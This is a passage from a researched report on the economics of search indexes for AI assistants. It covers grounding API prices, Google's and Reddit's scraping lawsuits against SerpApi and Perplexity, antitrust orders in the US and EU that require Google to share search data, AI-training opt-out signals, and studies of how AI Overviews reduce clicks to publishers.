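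Brave's prices have also gone up for some customers. In October 2025, Brave offered 2,000 free requests a month, a basic plan at $3 per 1,000 and a faster one at $5. By August 2026 it no longer offered the $3 plan, and the free allowance was a $5 credit, enough for 1,000 requests. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, have cut their headline prices.

These prices are low compared with what Google earns from people's searches. An average conventional search brings in about 4 cents, and a grounding query at $14 per 1,000 brings in 1.4 cents. In the earlier example, a person gave up 14 conventional searches a week and their assistant sent 24 machine queries. Google would lose 56 cents of advertising revenue and gain only 34 cents, even if it sold all 24 queries at the list price. Microsoft has much less to lose because few people use Bing.

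Large customers almost certainly don't pay list prices. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches a day as Google, which would be about 2.7 billion. If each search took three queries, ChatGPT would need about 8.2 billion queries a day, which would cost $42 billion a year at Google's list price and $15 billion at Brave's. At those prices, a company would demand a big discount or build its own index.

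### Why Microsoft and Google stopped selling plain results

An application programming interface, or API, lets one company's software request data from another's. Microsoft's Bing Search APIs returned ranked results that a developer could pass to any model or show on a website. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced much higher prices. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Search APIs Price Going Up 10x* (2023), the price per 1,000 requests rose from $1 to $10 for some ordinary uses and from $3 to $15 for others, and was between $28 and $200 for use with a large language model.

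Looking up a page costs Microsoft about the same whether a person or a model reads it. So the higher price for language models probably reflects what Microsoft thought AI companies would pay, or how much it wanted to protect its own chatbot, launched that month, from competitors. Only the first reason would suggest that an index is useful to a model.

Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025, after announcing the closure on 12 May. PPC Land estimated that the grounding service Microsoft recommended as a replacement cost 40 to 483% more. Its price has since fallen, but it is more restrictive than the APIs were. Microsoft describes it as an add-on for some of its own products and doesn't give other applications direct access to the output, so developers can no longer simply buy Bing's results to feed to a model on their own servers.

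Google has never sold its full results widely. Its Custom Search API allowed up to 10,000 queries a day at $5 per 1,000, which suited a website's search box better than a popular assistant. In January 2026, Google limited new search engines built with its custom search tools to 50 chosen domains, and gave existing ones that searched the whole web until 1 January 2027 to switch to an alternative.

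Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, testified in the Google antitrust case in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results the year before and Google had refused. OpenAI could already use Bing's results but believed that Google's would improve ChatGPT. Its request is better evidence that Google's index is useful than any list price. The refusal suggests that Google expected to lose more by strengthening ChatGPT than it could earn in fees.

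### Google's case against SerpApi

Companies that can't buy search results from Google may be able to buy copies from a scraper such as SerpApi, which sends Google automated searches that look like those of ordinary users and sells the results. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and the AI search company Perplexity among SerpApi's customers. *Mandated Google Search APIs Impact SerpApi*, an analysis from the investment research firm Sacra, argues that SerpApi's business depends on how little official access Google offers. Scraping would be less valuable if Google had to sell its results directly.

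Google estimated that SerpApi's volume had grown by as much as 25,000% in two years, to hundreds of millions of requests a day, according to PPC Land (2025). Novaknown reports that the company has revenue of "a few million dollars" and about 42 staff, which is hard to reconcile with that volume. If SerpApi makes 200 million requests a day and earns $5 million a year, it earns about 7 cents per 1,000 requests, compared with the $5 that Brave charges. Most of the requests may be failed attempts or retries, or Google's estimate may be too high. Many customers also use the results to track where websites rank on Google rather than to build assistants, and no other index can replace Google's for that purpose.

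Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of bypassing security measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in Google's results. The main measure is SearchGuard, which uses hidden browser tests and CAPTCHAs to block automated searches.

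SerpApi replied that it retrieves pages anyone can see, and that Google was the wrong party to bring the claim. PPC Land (2026) reported that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole case on 20 July 2026, parts of it permanently. According to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google’s DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, she ruled that bypassing a block on public search results does not violate the DMCA when the results contain no copyrighted content. Google could try again only over copyrighted images in its Knowledge Panels, the boxes of facts and pictures beside some results.

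Google amended its complaint against SerpApi in August, adding details of its licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*) and dropping its arguments about Shopping and Maps (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). SerpApi objected that none of the documents Google relied on mentioned SearchGuard or automated access. It also said the complaint identified only two specific works, a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays, and argued that neither was still under copyright.

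The judge dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November because Google had not said enough about who owned the content and what the licences allowed. She gave Google until the end of the month to correct the complaint or lose the case permanently. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she did not rule that scraping is lawful.

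Most of what Google adds to the web is the selection and order of the links, and the DMCA didn't protect those here. To use this law, Google has to base its claim on other people's photographs. If the rulings stand, it will have to rely mainly on technical barriers to stop people copying its ranking. Schwartz thinks these barriers have been working well against many scrapers.

### Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity

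Reddit, the discussion site, is in a stronger legal position. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, SerpApi and two other data companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy (Bloomberg Government, *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, 2025). Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, but Perplexity had no licence. Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop using the site.

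Reddit also says that it set a trap by publishing a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity was soon able to repeat what the post said. In its statement in Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies for allegedly using its content*, Perplexity said it would fight for people's right to "freely and fairly access public knowledge", but did not address the trap.

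In late July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to something any human visitor can read. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also thought it plausible that some Reddit snippets in Google's results are creative enough for copyright.

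The two rulings are less contradictory than they seem because, as Engelmayer noted, Google had said only that it held licences, whereas Reddit described terms in its agreement that restrict how Google may use the posts and require it to protect them. He dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, and a DMCA claim about tools for copying. Reddit still has to prove the facts it alleges, since at this stage a judge decides only whether they would support a claim.

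The ruling matters to companies that buy scraped results as well as those that sell them. Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because it had run the queries and set their terms. He also accepted that Reddit might have lost income, because Perplexity had little reason to pay for a licence while it could get the posts through SerpApi.

If Reddit's account is right, a company that could have bought results from Brave for half a cent each chose to get Google's in a way that risked a lawsuit. That suggests Google's results had something the others lacked, which, at least in this case, was Reddit's posts. Google had those posts because Reddit gave it access, so the dispute is better evidence for the value of Reddit than of Google's technology.

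### Is an index becoming a commodity?

A product is a commodity when buyers regard different sellers' versions as interchangeable and choose by price. This description fits the search indexes that several companies now offer AI developers. Syftly gives Brave and Exa similar relevance scores, 14.89 and 14.39, though it doesn't explain the scale. But Exa costs 40% more than Brave and takes nearly twice as long to respond, so it must offer some buyers something these figures don't measure.

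Some companies that sell search APIs repackage results from Google or Bing, so there are fewer independent indexes than search APIs. Brave crawls the web itself. Its index has 40 billion pages and gets more than 100 million updates a day, according to Sacra's *Brave's Independent Search Index*. Google says its own index covers hundreds of billions of pages. If that means 300 billion, Brave's is about 13% of the size. The gap in useful content could be much smaller, because many web pages repeat each other. However, a smaller index is most likely to lack obscure pages, which a language model is least able to replace from memory.

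The index must also be kept current. At 100 million updates a day, Brave would need 400 days to update each of 40 billion pages once. It presumably revisits news sites far more often than old forum threads, which leaves even longer gaps between updates for everything else. An outdated index would be less useful to an assistant that favors recent pages, as Claude seems to.

Brave uses the same index for its own search engine and its API, so it can spread the cost of crawling over both. Its search engine handles more than 1.6 billion queries a month, according to Sacra's *Brave's privacy-driven search flywheel*. That is about 53 million a day, or 0.4% of Google's volume, so Brave has far fewer clicks to learn from. The lack of clicks matters less to an API buyer whose model reads dozens of pages than to a person who looks at the first three.

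Other firms are also building their own indexes. Ecosia and Qwant, two European search engines that had depended mainly on Bing, formed a joint company in 2024 to build a European index, which began serving results in France in 2025. It started with French and German, so it is useful to those two companies but can't replace a worldwide index. Exa crawls the web to build an index designed for software instead of people. Perplexity says its index covers hundreds of billions of pages, and has sold access to it since September 2025 for $5 per 1,000 requests. If Reddit's allegations are true, a company with an index that large can still want Google's results.

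OpenAI has the strongest reason to build its own index because ChatGPT makes so many searches. Apple estimated in 2018 that running a general search engine would cost it an extra $6 billion a year, according to Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling in the antitrust case. That estimate covers more than an index, but it is still far below the $15 billion that ChatGPT's queries might cost at Brave's list price. OpenAI has built an index, but Turley testified in 2025 that the company was still years away from its goal of answering 80% of ChatGPT's searches with its own technology. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since OpenAI can raise enormous sums.

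### Why some websites admit only Google's crawler

A new search engine also needs websites to let its crawler fetch their pages. Site owners use a text file called robots.txt to state which pages crawlers may fetch. Most owners allow Googlebot because Google sends them visitors. They have good reason to block a crawler that uses their server capacity if the company running it sends them hardly any visitors.

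A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that ignoring the file doesn't breach the DMCA's ban on circumvention (Sookman, 2025). To enforce limits, site owners can put pages behind a paywall or block particular crawlers by their network addresses. Research described in the *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) found that controls on AI use were becoming more common.

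Google has an advantage in gathering pages that its rivals can't buy. It uses the same crawler for AI Overviews and ordinary search, so a publisher that blocks Googlebot to keep its articles out of AI answers also disappears from Google's results. Publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers with a setting called Google-Extended, according to PPC Land, but the setting doesn't cover AI Overviews. Google didn't begin testing a way to opt out of AI features in Search until June 2026, under pressure from the British competition regulator.

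Some sites now charge crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, introduced pay per crawl. The site owner sets a price per page, and a crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a payment request instead of the page. If sites charged a tenth of a cent per page, one pass through 40 billion pages would cost $40 million, and 100 million updates a day would cost another $36.5 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford that. At one cent a page, the updates alone would cost $365 million a year, while Google would still crawl most of the same pages for free.

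AI companies also pay some sites directly for their content. Reddit has licences with Google and OpenAI, and according to The Keyword, Microsoft has started paying publishers that contribute to Copilot's answers. A new index can hold billions of ordinary pages and still lack the few thousand sites its customers most want, because the owner of each site can ask for a separate contract.

### A shared signal about training

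On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would support a common way for sites to refuse AI training. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) attributes the proposal to Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, which also plans to support it, though some coverage credited the companies that announced it. Kelley submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards organisation that had been working on the subject for nearly two years.

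Until now, a website owner has had to write a separate rule for each company's crawler. Under the proposal, the owner adds one group of rules to robots.txt, named `__usage_ai-training`, that lists the pages companies may or may not use for training. A site that wants to refuse has to add this group, because an existing rule for "all crawlers" doesn't count (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will start following the new rules on 1 February 2027, and Google hopes to do so early that year (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and promises it only "in the coming months".

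The signal could make search indexes more valuable. If a site refuses training but stays in an index, future models will know less about it and will have to look it up. In the toy model, $k$ falls while $i$ stays the same. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new settings allow this, because an owner can refuse training, grounding or both and still appear in Bing. Google, however, will also treat the shared signal as a refusal of grounding in Gemini, so the same rule could leave a page available to Copilot but not to Gemini.

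The signal will do little for companies trying to build an index. Sites use it to specify what crawlers may do with their pages for training, but it gives sites no new reason to let crawlers in.

### Who gains from the demand

AI companies' demand for search has created a market that many firms can enter. A small company can sell lookups for half a cent each, and Google and Microsoft can't charge much more than 1.4 cents without losing customers to smaller competitors. Buyers who choose Google at list price are willing to pay roughly 0.9 cents more per lookup for its extra quality and the convenience of having search built into Gemini. Competition will probably keep the price low for common questions that several indexes can answer, with most of the benefit going to AI companies and their users.

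The harder an index is to copy, the more its owner can gain. Google has the widest coverage, the most clicks and access to sites that block other crawlers. It has mostly used these advantages to improve its own products instead of selling them, so their value shows up in its search revenue rather than in the price of grounding. But Google doesn't own the pages it indexes, so a site as useful as Reddit can charge both Google and its rivals for access, although most small sites can't.

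So far, value is moving mainly to a few owners of search indexes and websites. This could change if OpenAI answered most of ChatGPT's searches from its own index without losing accuracy, because Google's coverage would then be worth much less to other companies.

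## What have courts and regulators ordered Google to share, and what is that data worth?

Google refused when OpenAI asked to use its search results, but a court order may soon force it to supply them. An American judge and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have each ordered Google to share parts of its search engine with competitors, and both decided that AI companies could qualify. The better evidence of what the data is worth comes from how search engines learn from clicks, and from the poor sales of a dataset that Google offered earlier. The prices under the two orders won't measure its value, because the Commission has tied its price to Google's costs and the judge has based the terms for search results on contracts Google already had.

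### How chatbots entered a case about search

The US government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, over the deals that made Google the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google was paying about $26 billion a year for those defaults. Chatbots hardly featured in the 2023 trial, but they were a central subject of the 2025 hearing on remedies. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Judge Mehta wrote in his September 2025 ruling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

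Mehta found that a chatbot grounded in a search index does much the same job as a search engine for finding information. He thought such chatbots could threaten Google's dominance, so he barred Google from making the kind of exclusive deals for its AI products that it had made for search, and allowed AI companies to apply for its search data.

The rise of AI also led Judge Mehta to go easier on Google. The government wanted to ban Google from paying for default placement. Mehta refused, partly because AI companies had more money to compete with Google than rival search engines did. He hoped Google would not outbid them, and said he might reconsider if competition didn't recover. He also declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

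Google objects to giving AI companies anything, arguing that its conduct couldn't have harmed companies that "did not even exist during the relevant period" (quoted in Techyes' *Google search monopoly ruling appeal*, 2026). The government replies that Google itself proposed extending the ban on exclusive deals to AI products. It also cites the Microsoft antitrust case, in which an appeals court let a judge make Microsoft disclose technical information to makers of server software, even though the finding against Microsoft didn't involve servers.

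### What the American order covers

To get access, a company must become a "qualified competitor". It has to meet security and privacy standards and show that it plans to invest and compete in the search market or with companies in it. A technical committee advises on who should qualify.

| What Google must supply | What it is for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the data in its index | A head start in building an index | One snapshot, with no updates |
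| Some of its user data | Improving search quality | Excludes data that is mostly Google's own engineering |
| Ranked search results | Good results while a competitor builds its own engine | Five years, for at most 40% of queries in the first year and fewer later |
| Text advertisements | Income for the competitor | Five years |

Competitors have to pay for all of this. For results and advertisements, the terms must be no worse than those in Google's existing agreements.

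A competitor could use the snapshot to learn which pages exist, but the snapshot will start to go out of date as soon as Google delivers it. The ranked results would therefore be more useful to an assistant in the short run.

OpenAI would stay well within the 40% cap on those results if it reached its goal of answering 80% of ChatGPT's searches itself. Until then, it would need Bing or another index for some of the searches it couldn't answer itself. Mehta set the cap to make competitors develop their own search engines.

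### Where the appeal stands

Google filed notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. The same day, it asked Mehta to pause all four obligations until the appeal was over (MLex, *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit*, 2026). Google's vice president for regulatory affairs argued that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk (Mulholland, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). The government and the states filed their own appeal on 3 February because they still want the ban on payments (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

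Mehta denied the pause on 7 May. He agreed with the government that sharing was "still months away" and that Google couldn't yet point to any concrete harm, but he left Google free to ask again (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). In its opening brief, also from May, Google asks the appeals court to throw out the entire judgment.

Much of the appeal is about how far the exclusive deals held back Google's competitors. Google says Mehta should have worked out how much ground they would have gained without the deals, and restored only that. The government answers that nobody can reconstruct a decade of a changing industry, which it says Google's own expert admitted, and that the law requires only a reasonable way of undoing the consequences. The government may be right about the law, but it has therefore never estimated how much better competitors'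 search results would have been with more data.

When the government filed its final brief on 21 October, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument. Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out his order, and Google says the enforcers want measures that go beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). As of early December 2026, no competitor appears to have received any data under the American order.

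### The dataset almost nobody bought

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for very large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper that runs a search engine must share anonymised data about what people search for, which results they see, how those results rank and what they click. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The article doesn't require Google to share its index or supply results for other companies to show.

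Google began selling such a dataset in March 2024. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that a full quarter's data for the European Economic Area had about 30 billion rows and cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. The data was four and a half months old on average when buyers received it. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months.

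That rule and a similar one for results removed 90 to 100% of distinct queries and 30 to 40% of total volume. Only one company took a licence, and it has acquired only a small sample.

The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, and adopted its decision on 16 July. During the proceedings, Google argued that assistants weren't search engines, so their providers had no right to the data. It said they were virtual assistants, which people use for other purposes and which can't take someone to a website they name. The Commission pointed out that assistants do provide links, and found that their search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages like any search engine. One unnamed company told the Commission that it was building a search engine to serve about 80% of its traffic from its own index, the same share OpenAI is targeting.

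Assistants with a search function can therefore apply. Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an applicant needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. ChatGPT Search came out on 31 October 2024, so if the Commission counts from that date, OpenAI met the two-year requirement only this autumn. The Commission accepts that some genuine newcomers will be too small to qualify.

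On 31 August 2026, as Shi and colleagues note, the Commission also designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That law imposes duties on large online services, and the designation doesn't give OpenAI a right to Google's data. But it does make it harder for Google to argue in Europe that assistants aren't search engines.

### What Europe's new rules change

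Under the July decision, recipients will get daily batches of data for up to five years. Each batch will cover searches made at least seven days earlier. The data will include how long someone stayed on a result and whether they came back to the results page. Google can charge the cost of sharing the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital this requires. It can add a further margin only in exceptional cases, such as when the buyer is itself enormous.

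The Commission also replaced the rule that 30 people must have typed the same query. Google will instead break queries into parts, such as names, addresses and single words, and check the parts against a list. Thirty people may never have typed exactly "sow fescue after weedkiller clay soil", but that query could now be shared because each word is fairly common. Google must still remove queries that contain rare terms or are unusually long. It must also make details such as location less precise until each user is in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language.

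Google says sharing this data isn't safe. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said Europeans' private searches would reach "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). In April, Google told a Politico newsletter that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches to named people under the Commission's proposed rules. The final rules protect privacy more strictly than that draft. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* notes that the Commission dropped the exact time of each query and the device identifier, both of which would make it easier to connect one person's searches. Recipients must also pass an independent audit before they receive any data, and must keep it in a separate environment.

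DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google on privacy, asks who will check Google's own figures for its costs and for how much data it filters out (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Google has to submit its cost estimates to the Commission, but DuckDuckGo has reason to worry about the filtering, which made the first dataset nearly useless. Google must finalise its prices and begin sharing data by January 2027.

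### Why rare queries matter most

A search engine learns quickly from its first clicks on a query and slowly from later ones. Suppose 20% of the people who see a certain result click on it. An engine that has shown the result $n$ times can estimate that rate with a standard error, or typical error, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}}$$

The Commission puts Google's share of the world's searches at about 90% and Bing's at about 5%. If those shares held for every query, Google would have 18 times as much data as Bing on each one, and receiving all of Google's data would give Bing 19 times as much as it had before.

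| Times Bing has shown the result | Bing's error alone (percentage points) | Error with Google's data added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Suppose another page would get 30% of the clicks and ought to rank higher. Bing can already tell this from 1,000 views of each page, but with only five it would mostly be guessing, and Google's data would largely settle which page should rank higher. There are also queries that Google has received dozens of times and Bing has never received.

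Google's first dataset therefore left out the most useful part. It kept 60 to 70% of the query volume but at most a tenth of the distinct queries, and competitors had probably seen many of those already. This may be why it sold badly, but the age of the data or the lack of detail about what users did could also explain it. Google also excluded AI chatbots, whose makers could most easily have paid. Even at the highest price, a year of the data cost less than €40 million, while ChatGPT's searches might cost $15 billion a year at Brave's list price.

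The Justice Department argues that scale matters, and it has some evidence from Bing that extra searches improve quality. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser on Windows computers, and Mehta found that the added volume had helped Microsoft improve its desktop results until they were "nearly on par with Google". This finding also suggests that the benefit levels off, because Bing almost certainly reached that quality with far fewer searches than Google has. Google's data could help Bing more on phones, where it has had no comparable default.

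The data is less valuable if it is incomplete. PPC Land reproduces an example from the Commission's decision, in which the query "odm" can refer to hockey results or to a kind of manufacturer. Suppose 70% of users click a hockey advertisement, 10% an ordinary hockey link and 20% a link about manufacturers. A competitor that sees only the ordinary links would conclude that twice as many people want manufacturers as hockey, though four times as many want hockey. Under the final rules, Google must reveal that people clicked an advertisement but can hide the advertisement's address. The competitor would then know that most users clicked an advertisement, but not that they wanted hockey.

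### What an assistant could do with the data

In the earlier toy model, Google's user data would mainly raise $i$, the chance that the index contains and can supply what the language model needs. The data can't directly raise $k$, the information stored in the language model, because the Commission forbids recipients to train general-purpose AI models on it. Recipients also can't use the data to copy Google's results systematically.

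The Commission expects companies to use the data in several ways, some of which would help an AI assistant much more than others. An AI company could use a list of the pages people click on in Google to find what its own index is missing, and records of which pages satisfied people would help it rank pages. Google's data on how to lay out a results page would be of little use for an assistant that doesn't have one. An assistant also doesn't need much help with spelling, or with working out whether "jaguar" means the animal or the car, since it can use the rest of the conversation.

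Assistants also search differently from people, so their queries may not match the ones in Google's records. A person's click shows that a page looked promising or held their attention, which is only loosely related to whether the page contains the sentence a model needs. The seven-day delay makes the data useless for finding this morning's news, though it could still show which news sites people trust.

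The privacy rules will remove some of the data that would be most useful to assistants. Models are worst at recalling obscure people and organisations, and Google must delete queries that contain rare names. It must also delete unusually long queries, which people are more likely to type into an assistant. Google will share data from AI Mode, but only the first question in each session, so competitors won't see how people follow up. The Commission has put off deciding how Google should share data from Gemini.

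Better language models may also reduce search engines' need for click data. An engine can use a model to match a query it has never seen with pages of similar meaning, or with a common query that means nearly the same thing. Google suggested something similar to the Commission in May 2026, when it proposed replacing each rare query with the closest one that enough people had typed. The Commission concluded that its own method kept more of the data's usefulness. Google's method might turn "fescue after weedkiller" into "when to plant grass seed", for example, and the page that best answers the second query may not mention weedkiller. Still, a model that can interpret both queries needs fewer clicks to rank pages for either. Language models could therefore make a search index more valuable but reduce the value of the click records behind it.

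### How to read the fight over it

AI companies' interest in the data supports the view that language models and search engines are complements. OpenAI asked for Google's results before any court had ordered Google to share them, when OpenAI stood to gain only the results themselves. Its later requests are weaker evidence, because a competitor gains from anything that costs Google money or takes away an advantage, even if the competitor never uses the data. The same problem applies to the ratings companies gave the Commission for the importance of various kinds of data. They rated data on paid results 4.4 out of 5 and data on how long users spent reviewing results 4.2, but they had nothing to lose by giving high ratings.

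Google also has an interest in the outcome. According to PPC Land, it contacted more than 60 outside parties about the Commission's consultation, and at least 30 of them made submissions or contacted the Commission, mostly with views like Google's. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. This effort suggests that Google thinks the data would help its competitors, though it may also have been worried about its users' privacy or about regulators elsewhere copying the rules.

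In the American case, Google argues that AI companies don't need help because they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history". But people use ChatGPT for many things besides search, and when it does search, it has been able to use Bing. Its popularity shows that an assistant can attract users without Google's data, but not whether that data would improve its answers. In Europe, Google has argued that sharing would let competitors copy the output of its algorithms and free-ride on its investment. Both arguments can be true only if the data is valuable but not essential.

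The Commission, by contrast, claims that Google's search data makes its chatbots better than ChatGPT and Claude at finding things on the web. But Google also has a bigger index and access to more websites, so even if its chatbots are better at this, the search data may not be the reason.

The European order should make it easier to tell what the data is worth. From January, the price will be close to cost, so any company that turns the data down will probably do so because of the data itself or the conditions. The data will come from European searches, so it should improve answers about Polish tax offices more than answers about American ones. If the assistants that buy it get better at European questions but not at similar American ones, the click data will have caused the improvement. Sharing in America could make that comparison harder to interpret, but it is unlikely to start before the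 appeal court has at least heard the case.

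## Do AI answers weaken the websites that an index depends on?

Even if courts make Google share its index, they can't make people keep writing the pages in it. The erosion argument is that AI answers reduce visits to websites, so the sites bring in less money or fewer volunteers, people publish less, and the index gets worse.

If each step is roughly proportional to the one before, the damage to the index is

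$$\%\Delta\,\text{index quality} = \%\Delta\,\text{visits} \times a \times b \times c$$

where $a$ is the percentage change in a site's income for each 1% change in search visits, $b$ is the change in what it publishes for each 1% change in income, and $c$ is the change in index quality for each 1% change in publishing. Suppose search visits fall by 10%. If $a$ is 0.5 because half the site's income comes from search visitors, $b$ is 1, and $c$ is only 0.3 because much of what disappears repeats other pages, the index gets 1.5% worse. If any of the three is zero, the index isn't harmed at all.

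### How often each tool sends people to a website

In their desktop records, Shi and colleagues found that people went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. The units differ, because one session can contain several questions. ChatGPT's rate per message was lower still, at 1.3% for signed-in users in July 2025, the only month with good message records.

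People also use ChatGPT and Google for different things. Someone polishing a letter wasn't going to visit a website anyway, so a session without a referral isn't always a lost visit. Shi and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing ChatGPT sessions and Google searches that occurred during similar browsing, and the gap hardly changed. But they couldn't see what people typed, so the tasks may still have differed.

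The earlier example of a person who starts using an assistant gives a rough estimate of how many visits websites lose. At Google's average rate, the person's original 35 searches a week would lead to about 11 website visits. Afterwards, their 21 searches lead to 6.5 visits, and their 20 questions to the assistant, asked over about 11 sessions, add 0.6. Total visits fall by about a third. The real loss is probably smaller, because people tend to ask a chatbot questions that a short answer can settle, and those may have led to few clicks on Google too.

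Sites that depend on advertising do worst. Their share of ChatGPT's referrals is 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while reference, academic and software sites get larger shares. ChatGPT's referrals to publishers grew by 52% in a year, according to AdExchanger's *The AI search reckoning is dismantling open web traffic*, but from a tiny base. Over the ten months that Shi and colleagues studied, ChatGPT sent websites about 0.5% as many visits as Google did.

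Referral counts miss people who read an answer and visit a site days later. Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* reports that people were 20.5 percentage points more likely to visit a news site in the week after talking to an assistant about the news than after talking about something else. Only 1.1% of those visits appeared as referrals from the assistant. But people probably talk about the news when they are already following it, so many of these visits might have happened anyway.

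### What happens when AI Overviews disappear

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pew Research Center's study of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview only about 1% of the time.

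Google tends to show overviews for long queries and questions, which might have led to fewer clicks anyway. Scrunch found a similar gap for news searches, 20% compared with 30%, and attributes most of it to the kinds of search Google picks. The gap in the Pew study persisted after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but other differences may remain. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an overview.

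*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids most of these problems. It studied 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. For two weeks early in 2026, a randomly chosen 396 of them saw Google as usual, while the extension hid AI Overviews from another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

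PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* gives the results from the paper's June version. Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.62 times per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 times when they could see it, a fall of 39.8%. The share of these searches with no click to an outside website rose from 54% to 73%. The two groups behaved alike on searches without an overview, where the extension changed nothing, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

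Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 87% of them. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks.

Clicks on advertisements didn't measurably change, so the loss fell on websites and apparently not on Google. The evidence about Google is less certain. People clicked an advertisement only about 0.02 times per search with an overview, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change. PPC Land also cites the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which found that click-through on advertisements beside AI Overviews had fallen by 68% in 15 months. But Seer compared different periods, so other changes may have contributed.

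The loss of clicks across all searches is much smaller than 39.8%, because most searches have no overview. In the April version of the paper, people who saw overviews made an average of 16.0 clicks over the two weeks on searches that had one, and 35.4 on the rest. Hiding the overviews added 7.6 clicks, for a total of about 59. Overviews therefore reduced clicks to websites by 13%.

It is unclear whether this is getting worse. Search Engine Journal reports that the share of brand-name searches on which Google shows overviews rose from 61.3% in July 2026 to 73.3% in September. Yet according to AdExchanger, the share of searches with overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) also found that click-through on searches with overviews stopped falling in early 2026. People may be learning to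 skip the overviews. But the average click-through rate would also rise if Google added overviews to searches for a particular site, since people making those searches usually click anyway.

### Sending every search to AI Mode

AI Mode seems to reduce clicks more than AI Overviews do. Agarwal and Sen sent their third group to AI Mode, and those who stayed in the study clicked through 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. Many others in the group dropped out or got around the extension, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

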